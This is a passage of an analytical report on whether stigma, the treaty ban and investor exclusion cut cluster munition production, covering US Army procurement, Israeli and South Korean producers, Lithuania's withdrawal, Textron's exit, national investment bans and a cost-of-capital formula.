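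The slides closely fit what we would expect if condemnation had stopped orders for the weapon, since purchases ended while the Army still saw a need for it. They are also better evidence than a press release, because an Army program manager talking to people in the weapons business had little reason to exaggerate campaigners' influence. But "politically suitable" is vague and could refer to foreign opinion, Congress, or just the Pentagon's new rule. The slides also list the rate of unexploded grenades as a problem. Duds endanger the firing army's own advancing troops as well as civilians, so the Pentagon had a military reason to want fewer of them.

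The Army could also stop without much immediate loss. It had about 360,000 older, unguided cluster rockets in stock, each with 644 submunitions, or some 230 million in all. In Iraq and Afghanistan, it mostly needed to hit one building without destroying the street, and it used the single-warhead version of the guided rocket for that. Of the 648 missions in Rice's breakdown for that version, 96 percent were in cities or against insurgents. The cluster weapon the Army gave up in 2008 was meant for war against a large conventional army, and the Army was not fighting one at the time.

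### What replaced the cluster rocket

The Army still wanted to hit area targets, so it asked industry for a warhead that would do the same job without leaving anything explosive behind. It chose one that bursts about 30 feet above the ground and sprays metal fragments. In an interview in The National Interest's *US Army's Guided Multiple Launch Rocket System Is Getting a New Warhead*, a Lockheed Martin manager said the 2008 policy "created the need for an alternative warhead". Lockheed was selling the replacement, so it had no obvious motive to credit the policy if the Army had just wanted a better rocket.

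*GMLRS-AW*, from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), describes the resulting new 200-pound warhead, which holds about 182,000 tungsten fragments and no submunitions. In the main trial in late 2014, it met the Army's requirements in 10 of 12 missions but was not effective against certain targets, which the public summary doesn't identify. The Army approved full production in April 2015 and passed two more test missions that May, using revised targeting procedures.

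The Army planned to buy 18,072 of these guided rockets, about one for every twenty cluster rockets it had held in 2008. The guided rockets are far more accurate, so the Army would not have needed to replace the old ones one for one. But the testing office advised it to check whether a force could keep itself supplied in a major war, because fighting enemy artillery would now take more rockets.

So this substitution was real, and it left the Army somewhat worse off. Condemnation seems to have changed what a state outside the treaty bought, much as it changed the design of the Spider munition. Other armies may have needed less pressure to switch. Herby and Gabelnick (2024), in *No, NATO doesn't need to return to failed cluster munitions*, argue that many weapons with better accuracy and reliability have appeared since cluster munition production peaked in the Cold War. Gabelnick directs the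 Cluster Munition Coalition, so this is an argument the campaign itself makes for the ban. It also weakens the claim that the campaign reduced production, because if better weapons were available anyway, armies had a good reason to switch without any stigma.

### Did the stigma hold back safer designs?

The Army was developing a cluster rocket with fewer duds when it cancelled the program. In tests, a self-destruct fuze had cut the share of grenades left unexploded and dangerous to 0.15 percent. But the new policy counted every dud, dangerous or not, and the total was 3.7 percent, so the improved rocket did not meet the limit either. A looser rule would have let the Army replace some of its worst rockets with the new ones, so in that sense the pressure that stopped the purchases also prevented an improvement.

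Whether civilians lost much by this depends on how reliable the test figures are. Israel's M85 submunition also had a self-destruct device, and its manufacturer claimed a hazardous dud rate below 0.1 percent. Researchers from Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance group, studied M85 strike sites in Lebanon after the 2006 war and found that about 10 percent of the submunitions had failed to explode. Soft ground, trees and aging fuzes raise the dud rate. Campaigners cite results like these to explain why the convention bans nearly the whole class of weapon instead of setting a maximum dud rate.

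Technical difficulty and money also held back the safer designs. Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Defense News that earlier attempts had lowered the dud rate, but not below 1 percent at an acceptable cost and weight (Army Times, *US Army wants to manufacture 30,000 155mm cluster shells per year*, 2025). In 2017 the Pentagon complained that several years of budgets had put too little into replacements.

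But the stigma did not stop research into new designs. The Army budgeted more than $600 million for 2022 to 2029 to develop successors to its old cluster shells. It was willing to pay for a cluster munition that it could defend in public by citing the 1 percent limit.

### The retreat from the 2008 policy

The limit never took effect, because Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy on 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the deadline. The new policy let commanders use the old weapons in an emergency and set no date for retiring them. New purchases still had to meet the 1 percent standard or have "advanced features" to reduce the danger from duds. In his memorandum, Shanahan cited the growing capabilities of rival powers, and both he and the American commander in the Pacific said the US needed the weapons for a possible war with North Korea.

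The 2008 promise had been easy to make, because the Army could keep its stocks for ten years while it looked for a replacement. When the replacement was late, the Pentagon dropped the promise. It did so more than four years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so that war can't explain the whole retreat.

The war in Ukraine brought the old stocks back into use. Between July 2023 and October 2024, the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine. Three were of artillery shells, and two were of ballistic missiles carrying 300 or 950 submunitions each. It did not name the type in the last two announcements. The Pentagon, citing classified tests, said the shells had a dud rate below 2.35 percent, but historical data for the same submunitions show 6 to 14 percent. Some of the shells came from an American depot in Germany and crossed German territory,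 although Germany belongs to the convention.

Leaders of 22 countries expressed concern, but the transfers continued. The Biden administration argued that the shells would be useful against troops in trenches. According to Responsible Statecraft's *New US cluster bombs pose ‘severe, foreseeable dangers’*, 178 members of the House of Representatives voted against the transfers in 2023, too few to stop them. A House committee rejected another attempt in July 2025 by 42 votes to 15.

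American policy has since moved further from the norm. In December 2025 the United States voted against the yearly UN resolution supporting the convention for the first time since the resolution began in 2015. Russia cast the only other vote against. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine through companies from Türkiye, the United States and Bulgaria, which is a member of the convention.

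### How production restarted in Israel

The belief that Israel had stopped making cluster munitions came from a statement by Elbit Systems, a private arms company. Elbit bought Israel Military Industries (IMI) in 2018. IMI, while owned by the state, had developed an artillery shell called the M999 after foreign critics condemned Israel's use of older cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006. In October 2020 Elbit told the Dutch peace group PAX that it had ended production of the M999 submunition "as well as all other munitions that are prohibited" under the convention, but the Israeli government made no promise to stop production.

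The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) reports that in 2018, the same year as the sale to Elbit, the government set up a new state-owned arms company, Tomer, without any restriction on making cluster munitions. The US Army, which had begun testing the M999 design in 2017, adopted it as the XM1208. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a $210 million contract for Tomer to produce it over three years, more than Tomer's total sales of $173 million the previous year. The Pentagon awarded the contract without competition, under an exception for purchases in the public interest.

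The XM1208 shell releases nine submunitions over its target, and each bursts about a meter and a half above the ground into some 1,200 tungsten fragments. If the main fuze fails, there are four backups. The convention exempts a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions only if each one can pick out a single target, and these scatter fragments over an area. In a 2020 statement, Elbit itself treated the M999 as a banned weapon.

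This is a nearly pure case of displacement. A private company with foreign shareholders gave up the product under pressure from investors, and a state company with no private shareholders took it over, with a foreign government as the customer. Elbit's decision did remove one capable producer, at least officially. However, an Army publication from 2024 still lists Elbit as a production partner for the XM1208, and neither Elbit nor the Army answered The Intercept's questions about it. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2025) also records the remains in Lebanon of an M999 that Elbit reportedly produced in 2019, a year after the date the Monitor had earlier given for the end of Israeli production.

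The pressure on Elbit may have delayed the weapon, but probably not by the full seven years between the sale of IMI and the new contract. The Army spent much of that time testing the shell and adapting it to its requirements, and it would not have placed a large order before finishing. Once it was ready to buy, it seems to have had little trouble finding a maker. Similarly, if one AI developer gives up a dangerous capability, a state-backed developer could pick it up, especially if the research is already done and a government is willing to pay.

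The United States also wants to make the shell at home. In November 2025 the Army asked companies whether they could produce up to 30,000 a year, about 6 percent of American artillery shell production, which was then 40,000 a month. The Army needs new suppliers because Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, closed its production line in 2016. Companies' answers will show whether the stigma still deters them. Cancian expects the Army to keep its older cluster shells for emergencies even after it has the new ones.

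### South Korea, which never gave the weapon up

South Korea is a useful comparison with the United States. It is a rich democracy, an American ally and an arms exporter that also stayed out of the convention, so its officials and companies have faced much of the same criticism. But it has kept a domestic supply of cluster munitions. In June 2025, its defense ministry confirmed in response to an activist group's information request that a contractor had produced them in 2024, but it would not say which types. The Monitor found new production there again in 2026.

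The stigma has caused South Korea some embarrassment. In June 2024, the organizers of the Eurosatory arms fair near Paris removed cluster submunitions and rocket warheads from South Korea's stand after Amnesty International's French branch alerted them to the display. France is a member of the convention. But losing a display at one trade fair matters little to a government that expects to need the weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019), South Korea, China and Russia also argued before the ban that they could not afford to replace all their old submunitions with more reliable ones.

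The obvious difference from the United States is that South Korea faces a North Korean army massed within artillery range of Seoul. Cluster munitions are particularly good at hitting guns and troops spread over a wide area, which South Korea would have to do in the first hours of a war. If condemnation had been the main influence on countries outside the treaty, South Korea should have stopped too, or at least slowed down. But a lack of threat doesn't fully explain the American pause, because the United States also plans for a war in Korea. It kept its old stocks partly for that war but bought no new cluster munitions for it until 2025. One pair of countries isn't enough to separate the effects of condemnation and military threat, especially since the Americans had far more aircraft and guided weapons to use instead.

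### Lithuania leaves

Lithuania's parliament voted on 18 July 2024 to withdraw from the convention, by 103 votes to one with three abstentions (Perminas, 2024, *Lithuania leaves convention banning cluster munitions*). Lithuania notified the United Nations on 6 September, and the withdrawal took effect six months later, before any country left the landmine treaty.

Lithuania withdrew from the convention mainly because of Russia. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence said that Russia had become a direct threat since Lithuania joined, and that the convention should therefore be reconsidered. The defense minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, told parliament that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce in advance which weapons it would not use. He also complained that Lithuania could not buy cluster munitions, train with them, or allow their transfer to allies that had not joined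 the ban.

Lithuania gave a further reason for withdrawing in its formal notice, which the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024) reproduces. It had been among the first to sign in 2008 and had hoped that the other states in the region would follow, but Estonia, Latvia, Finland, Poland, Belarus and Russia never joined. A norm that countries adopt in the hope that their neighbours will too is hard to maintain next to a country that rejects it.

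The Lieber Institute's *When Security Prevails* quotes Kasčiūnas as saying that Lithuania had realized "as early as 2016" that joining was a mistake. If so, it stayed in for eight more years. It may have worried about the damage to its reputation from being the first to leave, or the matter may not have seemed urgent until Russia invaded Ukraine. Lithuania had not been a producer and is not on the 2026 list, so its exit has had more effect on what it may buy than on what anyone produces. But it could become a customer for producers outside the treaty and help keep their production lines open.

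### Restraint, or lack of need?

Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) argues that the United States benefited from the stigma for years and notes that it has not used cluster munitions in its own operations since 2009. The US army had called the weapons essential. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) says the stigma also influences other states outside the convention, citing protests by Israel and Cambodia when each believed that enemies had used cluster munitions against it.

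A country's protest against a cluster munition attack on it is weak evidence that it will limit its own production. Israel accused Iran in June 2025, and three months later an Israeli state company signed the contract with the Pentagon. The protests show that governments expect the accusation to hurt an enemy's reputation, but this doesn't seem to have affected what Israel was willing to make.

The rival explanation is that countries outside the treaty gave up little because they had little use for the weapon. The Congressional Research Service suggested in December 2017 that precision weapons might be making cluster munitions irrelevant, much as chemical weapons lost their military value between the world wars (Federation of American Scientists 2017). The wars of those years fit this view. So does the later return of large-scale artillery fighting in Ukraine, where both sides have used cluster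 munitions heavily since 2022 and the United States has sent Ukraine more.

But lack of need doesn't explain the American rocket. The Pentagon adopted a new policy in 2017 to keep its old stocks, Rice warned of a gap in 2019, and the Army paid for a substitute that worked less well against some targets. They would have had no reason to do this if the Army had thought the weapon useless. This suggests that the Army gave up some capability at least partly for political reasons.

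The norm seems to have influenced how the United States prepared for a possible war more than what it did once its officials were dealing with a real one. It probably deserves a good part of the credit for the end of the cluster rocket in 2008, but less for the years after 2017, when the Pentagon was openly looking for a new cluster shell and had not yet found one it wanted to buy in quantity. The case that the norm reduced production is weaker still for the other states outside the treaty, because few have published anything like Rice's slides and several have since gone back to making cluster munitions.

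## Did investors make companies give up cluster munitions?

Investors probably helped persuade Singapore Technologies Engineering to stop making cluster munitions in 2015. The evidence is much weaker for the American manufacturers that stopped, because they had already lost most of their orders. Textron, the last of them, blamed falling sales and the difficulty of getting export approvals. The fall in investment from $31 billion to $9 billion between two reports, the campaign's best-known figure, happened mainly because two companies had stopped production and dropped off the list.

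### How the campaign worked

The Cluster Munition Coalition and the Dutch peace group PAX set up the Stop Explosive Investments campaign to cut producers off from banks, insurers, pension funds and asset managers. PAX and a Belgian partner published the first report on these investments in October 2009 and the ninth edition in December 2018. *Explosive Investments* (Graf 2022), a legal study of this financing, explains that the campaign counted on boards to drop one product rather than risk the whole company's funding.

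Each edition of *Worldwide Investments in cluster munitions* started with a list of producers. The 2018 edition (Beenes and Uiterwaal, 2018) listed a company if there was good evidence that it had made cluster munitions or key parts since 30 May 2008, when governments agreed on the text of the ban, or had recently begun planning to make them. It listed these companies however little of their revenue came from the weapon, because a company can move money freely between its divisions.

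The research firm Profundo then searched stock exchange filings, annual reports and financial databases for loans, underwriting, and holdings of shares and bonds. The campaign published the investors' names in a "Hall of Shame". It put 48 institutions with strict exclusion policies in a "Hall of Fame", and listed 62 more, including HSBC and Royal Bank of Canada, as "Runners-Up" whose policies had gaps. Norway's state pension fund was both a Runner-Up and in the Hall of Shame, because it had a policy against cluster munitions but still held $4.4 million in a listed producer.

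The campaign's model policy rules out every financial link with a producer, including shares held through index funds (which buy whatever shares make up a market index), money managed for clients, and loans to the producer's civilian projects. The campaign also asks investors to tell the company why they are leaving. Otherwise the company might see only that someone had sold shares.

### What the investment bans cover

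Belgium was the first country to make this kind of exclusion law. In 2007 its parliament voted unanimously to extend an existing ban on financing antipersonnel mines to cluster munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Ban Investment in Cluster Munitions* (2009). By 2018 eleven countries had such laws, and PAX's *Countries' best practices*, a chapter of the 2018 report, found large differences among those laws. In 2026 twelve countries had them.

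| Country and year | What the law covers | Main gaps in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2007 | Loans, guarantees and an investor's own purchases of a producer's shares and bonds | Index funds; civilian projects; no official list of producers |
| Ireland, 2008 | Central government money | All private investors; index-based derivatives |
| Luxembourg, 2009 | Anyone who "knowingly" finances cluster munitions | No definition of financing |
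| New Zealand, 2009 | Anyone who invests intending or knowing that the money will go into the weapon | Possibly general loans to producers |
| Italy, 2011 | Financial assistance to production | No definition of assistance; possibly financing abroad |
| Netherlands, 2013 | Financial firms' own loans to and holdings in producers | Funds with less than 5 percent in producers; civilian projects |
| Switzerland, 2013 | Direct financing of the weapon, and shares or bonds bought to get around that ban | General loans and most shareholdings |
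| Spain, 2015 | Financing "by any means" | No matching offence in the penal code |

Liechtenstein's law resembles the Swiss one, and those of Samoa and Saint Kitts and Nevis resemble New Zealand's.

The most serious gap is loans for general corporate purposes, which a company can spend as it likes. Beenes and Uiterwaal never found a loan made specifically to produce cluster munitions, so a law that bans only financing of the weapon itself bans something that hardly ever happens. The ordinary loans that keep a producer in business remain legal. The Belgian and Dutch laws avoid this problem by covering the whole company, but both exempt separate civilian projects. A producer can borrow for a civilian project and spend the money this frees up on the weapon.

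Index funds are nearly as large a gap. The Dutch exemption for funds with less than 5 percent of their holdings in producers covers most index funds, because arms makers rarely account for that much of an index. Textron belonged to the S&P 500, so any fund that copied that index had to buy its shares.

Enforcement is also uneven. Belgium's law required the government to publish a list of banned companies within about a year, but the government still had not published one more than ten years later. The Dutch financial regulator, by contrast, supervises the ban, works with the industry on a list of producers, and can fine an institution up to €1 million. In Italy, violators face three to twelve years in prison, but the law did not make anyone responsible for finding them. A more detailed Italian bill was still before the Senate in August 2018.

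Banks influenced some of these laws. Luxembourg's banking and fund associations asked for the law to include the word "knowingly", arguing that a bank could never be certain that a client had no link to cluster munitions. In 2016, the lower house of the Swiss parliament rejected a motion to extend the country's ban to all investments in producers. These laws probably did more to stigmatize cluster munitions than to cut off funding for their producers.

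### What the totals measure

In 2017 PAX found that 166 institutions had invested $31 billion in six producers: two in China, two in South Korea, and Textron and Orbital ATK in the United States (Cluster Munition Coalition). A year later, it found that 88 institutions had invested $8.7 billion in seven producers. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Precipitous drop in cluster munitions investments shows impact of global ban* (2018) presented the drop as the ban's "extraordinary impact", but said it was "due in part" to the two American companies having stopped production.

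The removal of these two companies from the list can account for the whole $22 billion fall. Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production* puts the earlier investment in them at nearly $25 billion. Beenes and Uiterwaal moved the two companies to an appendix, where the investments add up to almost $40 billion. Northrop Grumman's takeover of Orbital ATK may have inflated that figure, but it doesn't suggest that investors left.

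The number of investors fell for similar reasons. Of the 104 institutions that left the list, 63 had invested only in one or both of the American companies. Another 26 dropped out because their loans or other services were too old to count, and 15 because their holdings in Asian companies had shrunk below the reporting threshold of 0.1 percent. Some of these 41 may have been avoiding cluster munitions, but the figures don't show whether they were. The list also gained 26 new institutions.

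So most of the fall in recorded investment happened because companies left the list, and that fall can't also be what made them leave. The longer trend has the same problem. Graf puts the total at $43 billion in 2012 and attributes a $19 billion drop the next year to Lockheed Martin leaving the list, but also counts the decline from $43 billion to under $9 billion as a success of stigmatization. That would be right only if stigma made the companies stop making cluster munitions, which the totals can't establish.

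The totals are also incomplete and probably too low. Graf points out that many loans are confidential, that companies without public shares are hard to trace, and that the reports leave out small holdings. The totals can also rise without any investor changing its mind. Between 2016 and 2017 the total rose from $28 billion to $31 billion, although the number of listed producers fell from seven to six.

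The investors' home countries are better evidence that the campaign changed some investors' behavior. From 2009 to 2017, when the American companies were still on the list, the number of investors from countries that had joined the convention fell steadily while the number from other countries rose, according to Graf. This is what we would expect if the ban persuaded European institutions to leave and others took their place. The change in who owned the companies didn't necessarily leave them with less money.

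By 2018 only seven of the 88 investors came from countries in the treaty, and they held $27.5 million, or 0.3 percent of the total. That small share may overstate the treaty's effect, because nearly all the money was by then in Chinese and South Korean companies, and about 90 percent of it came from investors in those two countries. European funds may have had little reason to own these companies anyway. Six of the seven investors came from Australia, Britain, Canada and Norway, which had no law against such investment, and the other came from Switzerland, which had a weak one.

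### Textron

Textron made the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb whose submunitions are designed to detect and strike vehicles. By 2014 it had supplied more than 7,900 of these bombs, mainly to the US Air Force. But *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen 2016) reports that the United States had budgeted no new money for the weapon since 2007. Foreign sales, each of which required the US government's permission, kept it in production. The government had announced sales to India, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. The Indian order, proposed in 2008, could have been worth $375 million, according to BankTrack, a group that monitors bank lending.

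In 2015 Saudi Arabia used the weapon in Yemen, the first documented use by a foreign buyer. Human Rights Watch field researchers found unexploded submunitions and evidence of attacks near civilians. Both findings were awkward for the US government, which allowed exports because the weapon supposedly failed less than 1 percent of the time, and only on the condition that buyers use it away from civilians.

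Wareham, in *Statement during the Open Society Foundations' Event*, describes how pressure on Textron grew. A local reporter began asking questions in Providence, Rhode Island, where the company has its headquarters. Peace groups demonstrated outside the building, and more than 3,000 people signed a petition. In April 2016 police arrested three activists who had chained themselves to the front doors. On 27 May the press revealed that the White House had suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia. On 16 June the House of Representatives voted 216 to 204 against writing the suspension into law. In July protesters gathered at the Massachusetts plant of Textron's weapons unit.

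On 30 August, Textron's board decided to end production of its cluster weapon. Textron's *Form 8-K* (2016), a notice to the American securities regulator, says it did so "in light of reduced orders". The weapon relied on foreign sales that needed approval from the administration and Congress, and "the current political environment has made it difficult to obtain these approvals." The notice doesn't mention investors.

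The evidence therefore best supports orders and export licences as the way pressure reached the producer. The two were closely connected because, with no American purchases, a refused export licence meant a lost sale. The timing also fits, since PAX had listed Textron in every edition of its report since 2009 without getting it to stop, but the company stopped three months after the US government suspended transfers to Saudi Arabia. Stigma still played a part, because evidence of civilian harm in Yemen led to the suspension, but it seems to have affected Textron mainly through the US government.

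Investors probably had less influence. Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* (2016) reports that 49 institutions still had $12.4 billion in Textron that year. The company's market value was only about $9.5 billion to $11 billion that summer. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes loans and underwriting, but Textron clearly had plenty of willing financiers.

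Textron's accounts also show no clear effect of exclusion on its cost of capital, though they don't rule out a small one. According to its *10-K* for 2016, the annual report it files with the regulator, $100 invested in its shares at the end of 2011 had grown to about $266 five years later, compared with $198 for the S&P 500. Its interest bill fell in 2015, partly because of "favorable borrowing costs". Textron was also buying back its own shares, so it didn't need new shareholders to fund its business.

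Still, the campaign had some reason to think investors mattered. It quoted a financial analyst who said many investors, especially in Europe, had excluded Textron because of weapons treaties. Cluster munitions were a small part of Textron's business, which had $13.8 billion in revenue, mostly from aircraft, helicopters and industrial products. Once orders had stopped, the chance to win back those investors may have given Textron one more reason to close the line instead of waiting for another customer. The closure was also part of a wider restructuring that cut about 1,700 jobs, so management was already looking for operations to cut.

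In 2016 the Stop Explosive Investments campaign said that financial pressure had "likely" affected Textron's decision, and it accurately reported the company's own reasons. Its later leaflet claimed that Textron itself had cited such pressure, but Textron's filings do not support that. Wareham argues that activists and the treaty made the difference "even if Textron will never admit it". A company may well hide the influence of its critics, and a securities filing need not list every motive, so Textron's silence is not evidence for or against the campaign's influence.

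Textron made its last delivery in the second quarter of 2017. After it stopped production, it still had contracts in 2018 to support the American stockpile and to help India test the weapon.

### The other companies that stopped

Singapore Technologies Engineering is the campaign's strongest example. PAX's *Worldwide Investments in Cluster Munitions* (2014) listed it as a producer, and in November 2015 the company announced that it was "now no longer in the business of designing, producing and selling" cluster munitions. According to Human Rights Watch (2016), its president said the decision came after investors had repeatedly asked about the company's position on weapons banned by international law. Singapore's government had not changed its policy, so a change in the law can't explain the company's exit.

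Even here, the investors had asked questions, which is different from selling their shares or refusing loans. Nothing in the president's explanation suggests that borrowing or raising money had become more expensive for the company. The questions may have worked by making the product embarrassing, or by giving managers a respectable reason to drop a product that no longer earned much. The company's order book would help to show which explanation is right. The United States had also announced sales of Textron's weapon to Singapore, so Singapore's armed forces may not have depended on the local manufacturer.

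The leaflet makes the same claim about Lockheed Martin but includes no statement from the company. The US Army had decided in 2008 to stop buying Lockheed's cluster rocket, and Lockheed went on to sell the rocket's replacement. Lockheed could therefore renounce cluster munitions and lose very little, whatever its investors thought.

Orbital ATK had an even simpler reason to stop, because its customer, Textron, decided to end production in 2016. Orbital ATK made the rocket motor for Textron's weapon and delivered the last one that year. In 2017 it told PAX that it had finished. Its public declaration that cluster munitions "have no place in the arsenal of modern armies" was a much stronger condemnation than anything in Textron's filings, but it came after Orbital ATK had lost its customer.

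*Modernizing the U.S. Munitions Arsenal*, a March 2018 policy brief sponsored by Orbital ATK, described government action against investment as a "direct threat" to the financing of cluster munitions. But a company that wants to sell new munitions has an interest in arguing that the old ones have no future. The brief is good evidence that the industry, including Orbital ATK, knew about the investment bans, but weaker evidence that the bans had changed Orbital ATK's plans.

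Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK in June 2018 and inherited a contract to test aging cluster bombs for the US Air Force. PAX didn't count this as production, but it urged investors to press the company to end the work. Northrop ended it in January 2021. Its chief executive, Kathy Warden, said the company needed to be "thoughtful about potential human rights implications", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Contractor Distances Itself from Cluster Munitions*. Human Rights Watch concluded that Northrop had come to value avoiding the label of a cluster munition producer more than keeping the contract.

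That seems right, and Warden's explanation fits reputational pressure better than any of Textron's. But Northrop was giving up a sideline, as Motorola was when it renounced landmine work in 1997. Part of the business Northrop had bought came from Alliant Techsystems, which had refused to make Motorola's pledge when mines were still an important product. Over two decades, companies seem to have been more willing to renounce a weapon when it was worth less to their business.

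### Makers that investors could not move

South Korea's producers had private shareholders and faced much the same pressure from the campaign as the American companies, but they kept working on cluster munitions. Hanwha, a large conglomerate, confirmed to the Norwegian state pension fund in 2007 that it made them. It removed two of them from its website between 2010 and 2012, but also produced 42,800 submunitions in 2011 and applied for a patent on a new fuze in 2017. Poongsan told PAX in 2016 that it had stopped making two types of cluster shell, then advertised a third the following year. A newcomer, LIG Nex1, began mass-producing a missile with a cluster warhead in 2017.

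Unlike Textron, these companies had home governments that still wanted to buy cluster munitions. They also had domestic investors who were still willing to invest. South Korea's National Pension Service alone had $427 million in listed producers in 2018. A European fund could therefore refuse to own shares in Hanwha without leaving the company short of orders or money.

Hanwha eventually parted with the business in 2020 by moving its cluster munition work into a separate company, Korea Defense Industry. This let Hanwha's shareholders own a company that no longer made the weapon, but South Korea was still producing cluster munitions in 2024. Such a split looks like an exit on a list of companies, but it probably doesn't change the number of production lines.

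State ownership protects a producer from investor pressure more completely. PAX usually left state-owned makers off its list because it could find no outside investors in them. The exceptions were China's Norinco and China Aerospace Science and Industry, which have no publicly traded shares but do borrow. Their loans and other financing came from Chinese institutions, most of which were unlikely to worry about a Dutch list. The campaign could not pressure producers in North Korea or Myanmar through investors.

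The effect of investor pressure depended heavily on who owned the manufacturer, as cases in India and Israel show. Bharat Dynamics, an Indian missile maker, joined the list in 2018 after the government sold some of its shares in the company on the stock exchange. Israel Military Industries had made cluster munitions for years but was never on the list while the state owned it. When Elbit Systems, a private company, was about to buy it in 2018, PAX wrote to Elbit and published the names of six of Elbit's investors, including BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank and Vanguard. Elbit would not promise to stop production at the time. Two years later it announced that it had stopped, but the work later passed to Tomer, a state-owned company that investors could not pressure.

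### European investors since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine made many European investors reconsider their refusal to invest in arms makers. The Swedish bank SEB, one of the campaign's Runners-Up, barred its funds from the defence industry in 2021. In 2022 it allowed some of them to buy defence shares again, but not shares in makers of cluster munitions. In June 2025 the European Commission similarly proposed narrowing which "controversial weapons" certain sustainable investment indexes must exclude. The list would cover only weapons banned by treaties that most member states have joined, and would still include cluster munitions and antipersonnel mines.

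Investors have relaxed their exclusions for arms in general, but the exclusion for cluster munitions seems to have survived. It is hard to tell how strictly investors apply it, because PAX's series of reports stopped in 2018. The treaties give investors a clear rule, which has lasted better than broader rules based only on an institution's own view of the arms trade. New production in Romania will make the exclusion harder to keep, since Romania belongs to the European Union and European funds now want to help pay for rearmament.

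## How much does investor exclusion raise a company's cost of capital?

Selling existing shares seems to raise a company's cost of capital very little. In the best-known model, exclusion on its present scale in the United States adds less than one basis point, which is consistent with the lack of a clear effect in Textron's accounts. Refusing loans can have a considerably larger effect. After many large banks restricted their lending to coal, the companies that depended on those banks borrowed less and closed power plants sooner.

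### From the sale of a share to a cancelled project

If many investors sell a company's shares for ethical reasons, other people will buy them only at a lower price, even if the company's expected profits haven't changed. At that price, the buyers earn a higher yearly return on the same profits. The company must then offer new investors the same return, so it has no reason to start a project that would earn less.

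Suppose a company pays $10 a year on each share, forever, and a share costs $100, so investors earn 10 percent. If exclusion pushes the price down to $99, buyers earn 10.1 percent, and the company's cost of capital has risen by 10 basis points. A planned factory that would earn 10.05 percent is no longer worth building. Few projects have returns that close to the cost of capital, so a small rise cancels very few of them. The price also has to stay down to affect the company. If it recovers within two weeks, a company that raised no money in those weeks has lost nothing.

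When an investor sells existing shares, the company's cash doesn't change. A lower share price hurts the company mainly when it wants to issue new shares. New shares, new bonds and bank loans bring money to the company itself, so if an investor or bank refuses to provide it, the company has to find it elsewhere. The effect of a refusal depends on how easily the company can do that, and a company that funds its projects from profits may not need outside money.

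### A formula for the effect of selling shares

Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, worked out how large the price effect should be. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2025. They compare two imaginary stock markets. In one, all investors care only about return and risk. In the other, some investors refuse to own a targeted group of companies and buy the remaining "clean" ones, while everyone else takes the shares they leave behind. The difference that exclusion makes is approximately

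ΔR − ΔR* ≈ MRP × V_D × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

- ΔR is the expected return on targeted stocks minus the expected return on clean stocks when some investors exclude. ΔR* is the same gap when nobody does.
- MRP is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares compared with a safe asset.
- V_D is the targeted companies' share of the stock market's total value.
- γ is the share of all investors' wealth that belongs to those who exclude.
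- ρ is the correlation between the returns on targeted and clean stocks. If it were 1, the two would always move together.

Investors who don't exclude have to absorb the shares that excluders won't hold, and γ/(1 − γ) is the ratio of the excluders' wealth to theirs. A larger V_D means there is more to absorb. Owning too much of one kind of stock is risky, and MRP sets the reward for bearing risk. But these investors can sell clean stocks to the excluders in exchange. If the two kinds of stock rise and fall almost together, the swap hardly changes anyone's risk, so a tiny cut in the targeted stocks' price is enough to make it happen. The term 1 − ρ² measures the part of the targeted stocks' movements that clean stocks can't reproduce. This version of the formula also assumes the targeted stocks are about as volatile as the whole market.

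For the United States, Berk and van Binsbergen counted a company as targeted if it was in the FTSE US stock index but not in FTSE4Good, a version of the index that screens companies on social and environmental grounds. Targeted companies made up 27 percent of the market, and the correlation was 0.93. The authors used a market risk premium of 6 percent. For γ they took the share of mutual fund money in ESG funds, which choose companies by environmental, social and governance standards. It was just under 2 percent. With γ at 1.97 percent, the sum is

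0.06 × 0.27 × (0.0197/0.9803) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.000044

or 0.44 basis points. On a $1 billion project that is about $44,000 a year, and no board would cancel the project for that. If the other inputs stay the same and only the excluding share changes, the formula gives these results:

| Share of wealth that excludes | γ/(1 − γ) | Rise in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 2% | 0.02 | 0.44 |
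| 10% | 0.11 | 2.4 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 22 |
| 80% | 4 | 88 |
| 90% | 9 | 197 |

The effect grows slowly at first and then fast, because each new excluder puts more shares up for sale and leaves one fewer possible buyer. The highest estimates of γ, about a third, come from industry groups that promote this kind of investing. At that level, the cost of capital rises by 10 or 11 basis points. For it to rise by one percentage point, excluders would have to hold about 82 percent of all wealth. Berk and van Binsbergen likewise conclude that excluders would need to make up more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect, which they consider unrealistic.

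The estimate depends somewhat on which companies count as targeted. When Berk and van Binsbergen counted only stocks that no socially conscious mutual fund owned, the targeted share of the market fell to 18 percent and the correlation with other stocks fell to 0.8. The estimated rise in the cost of capital nearly doubled to 0.79 basis points, which is still negligible. A campaign against a single weapon targets a far smaller share of the market. If, for example, the weapon's makers are 0.1 percent of the market, their correlation with other stocks is 0.5, and investors with a third of all wealth exclude them, the formula gives about 0.2 basis points. V_D would be higher for AI companies, which are a much larger part of the market.

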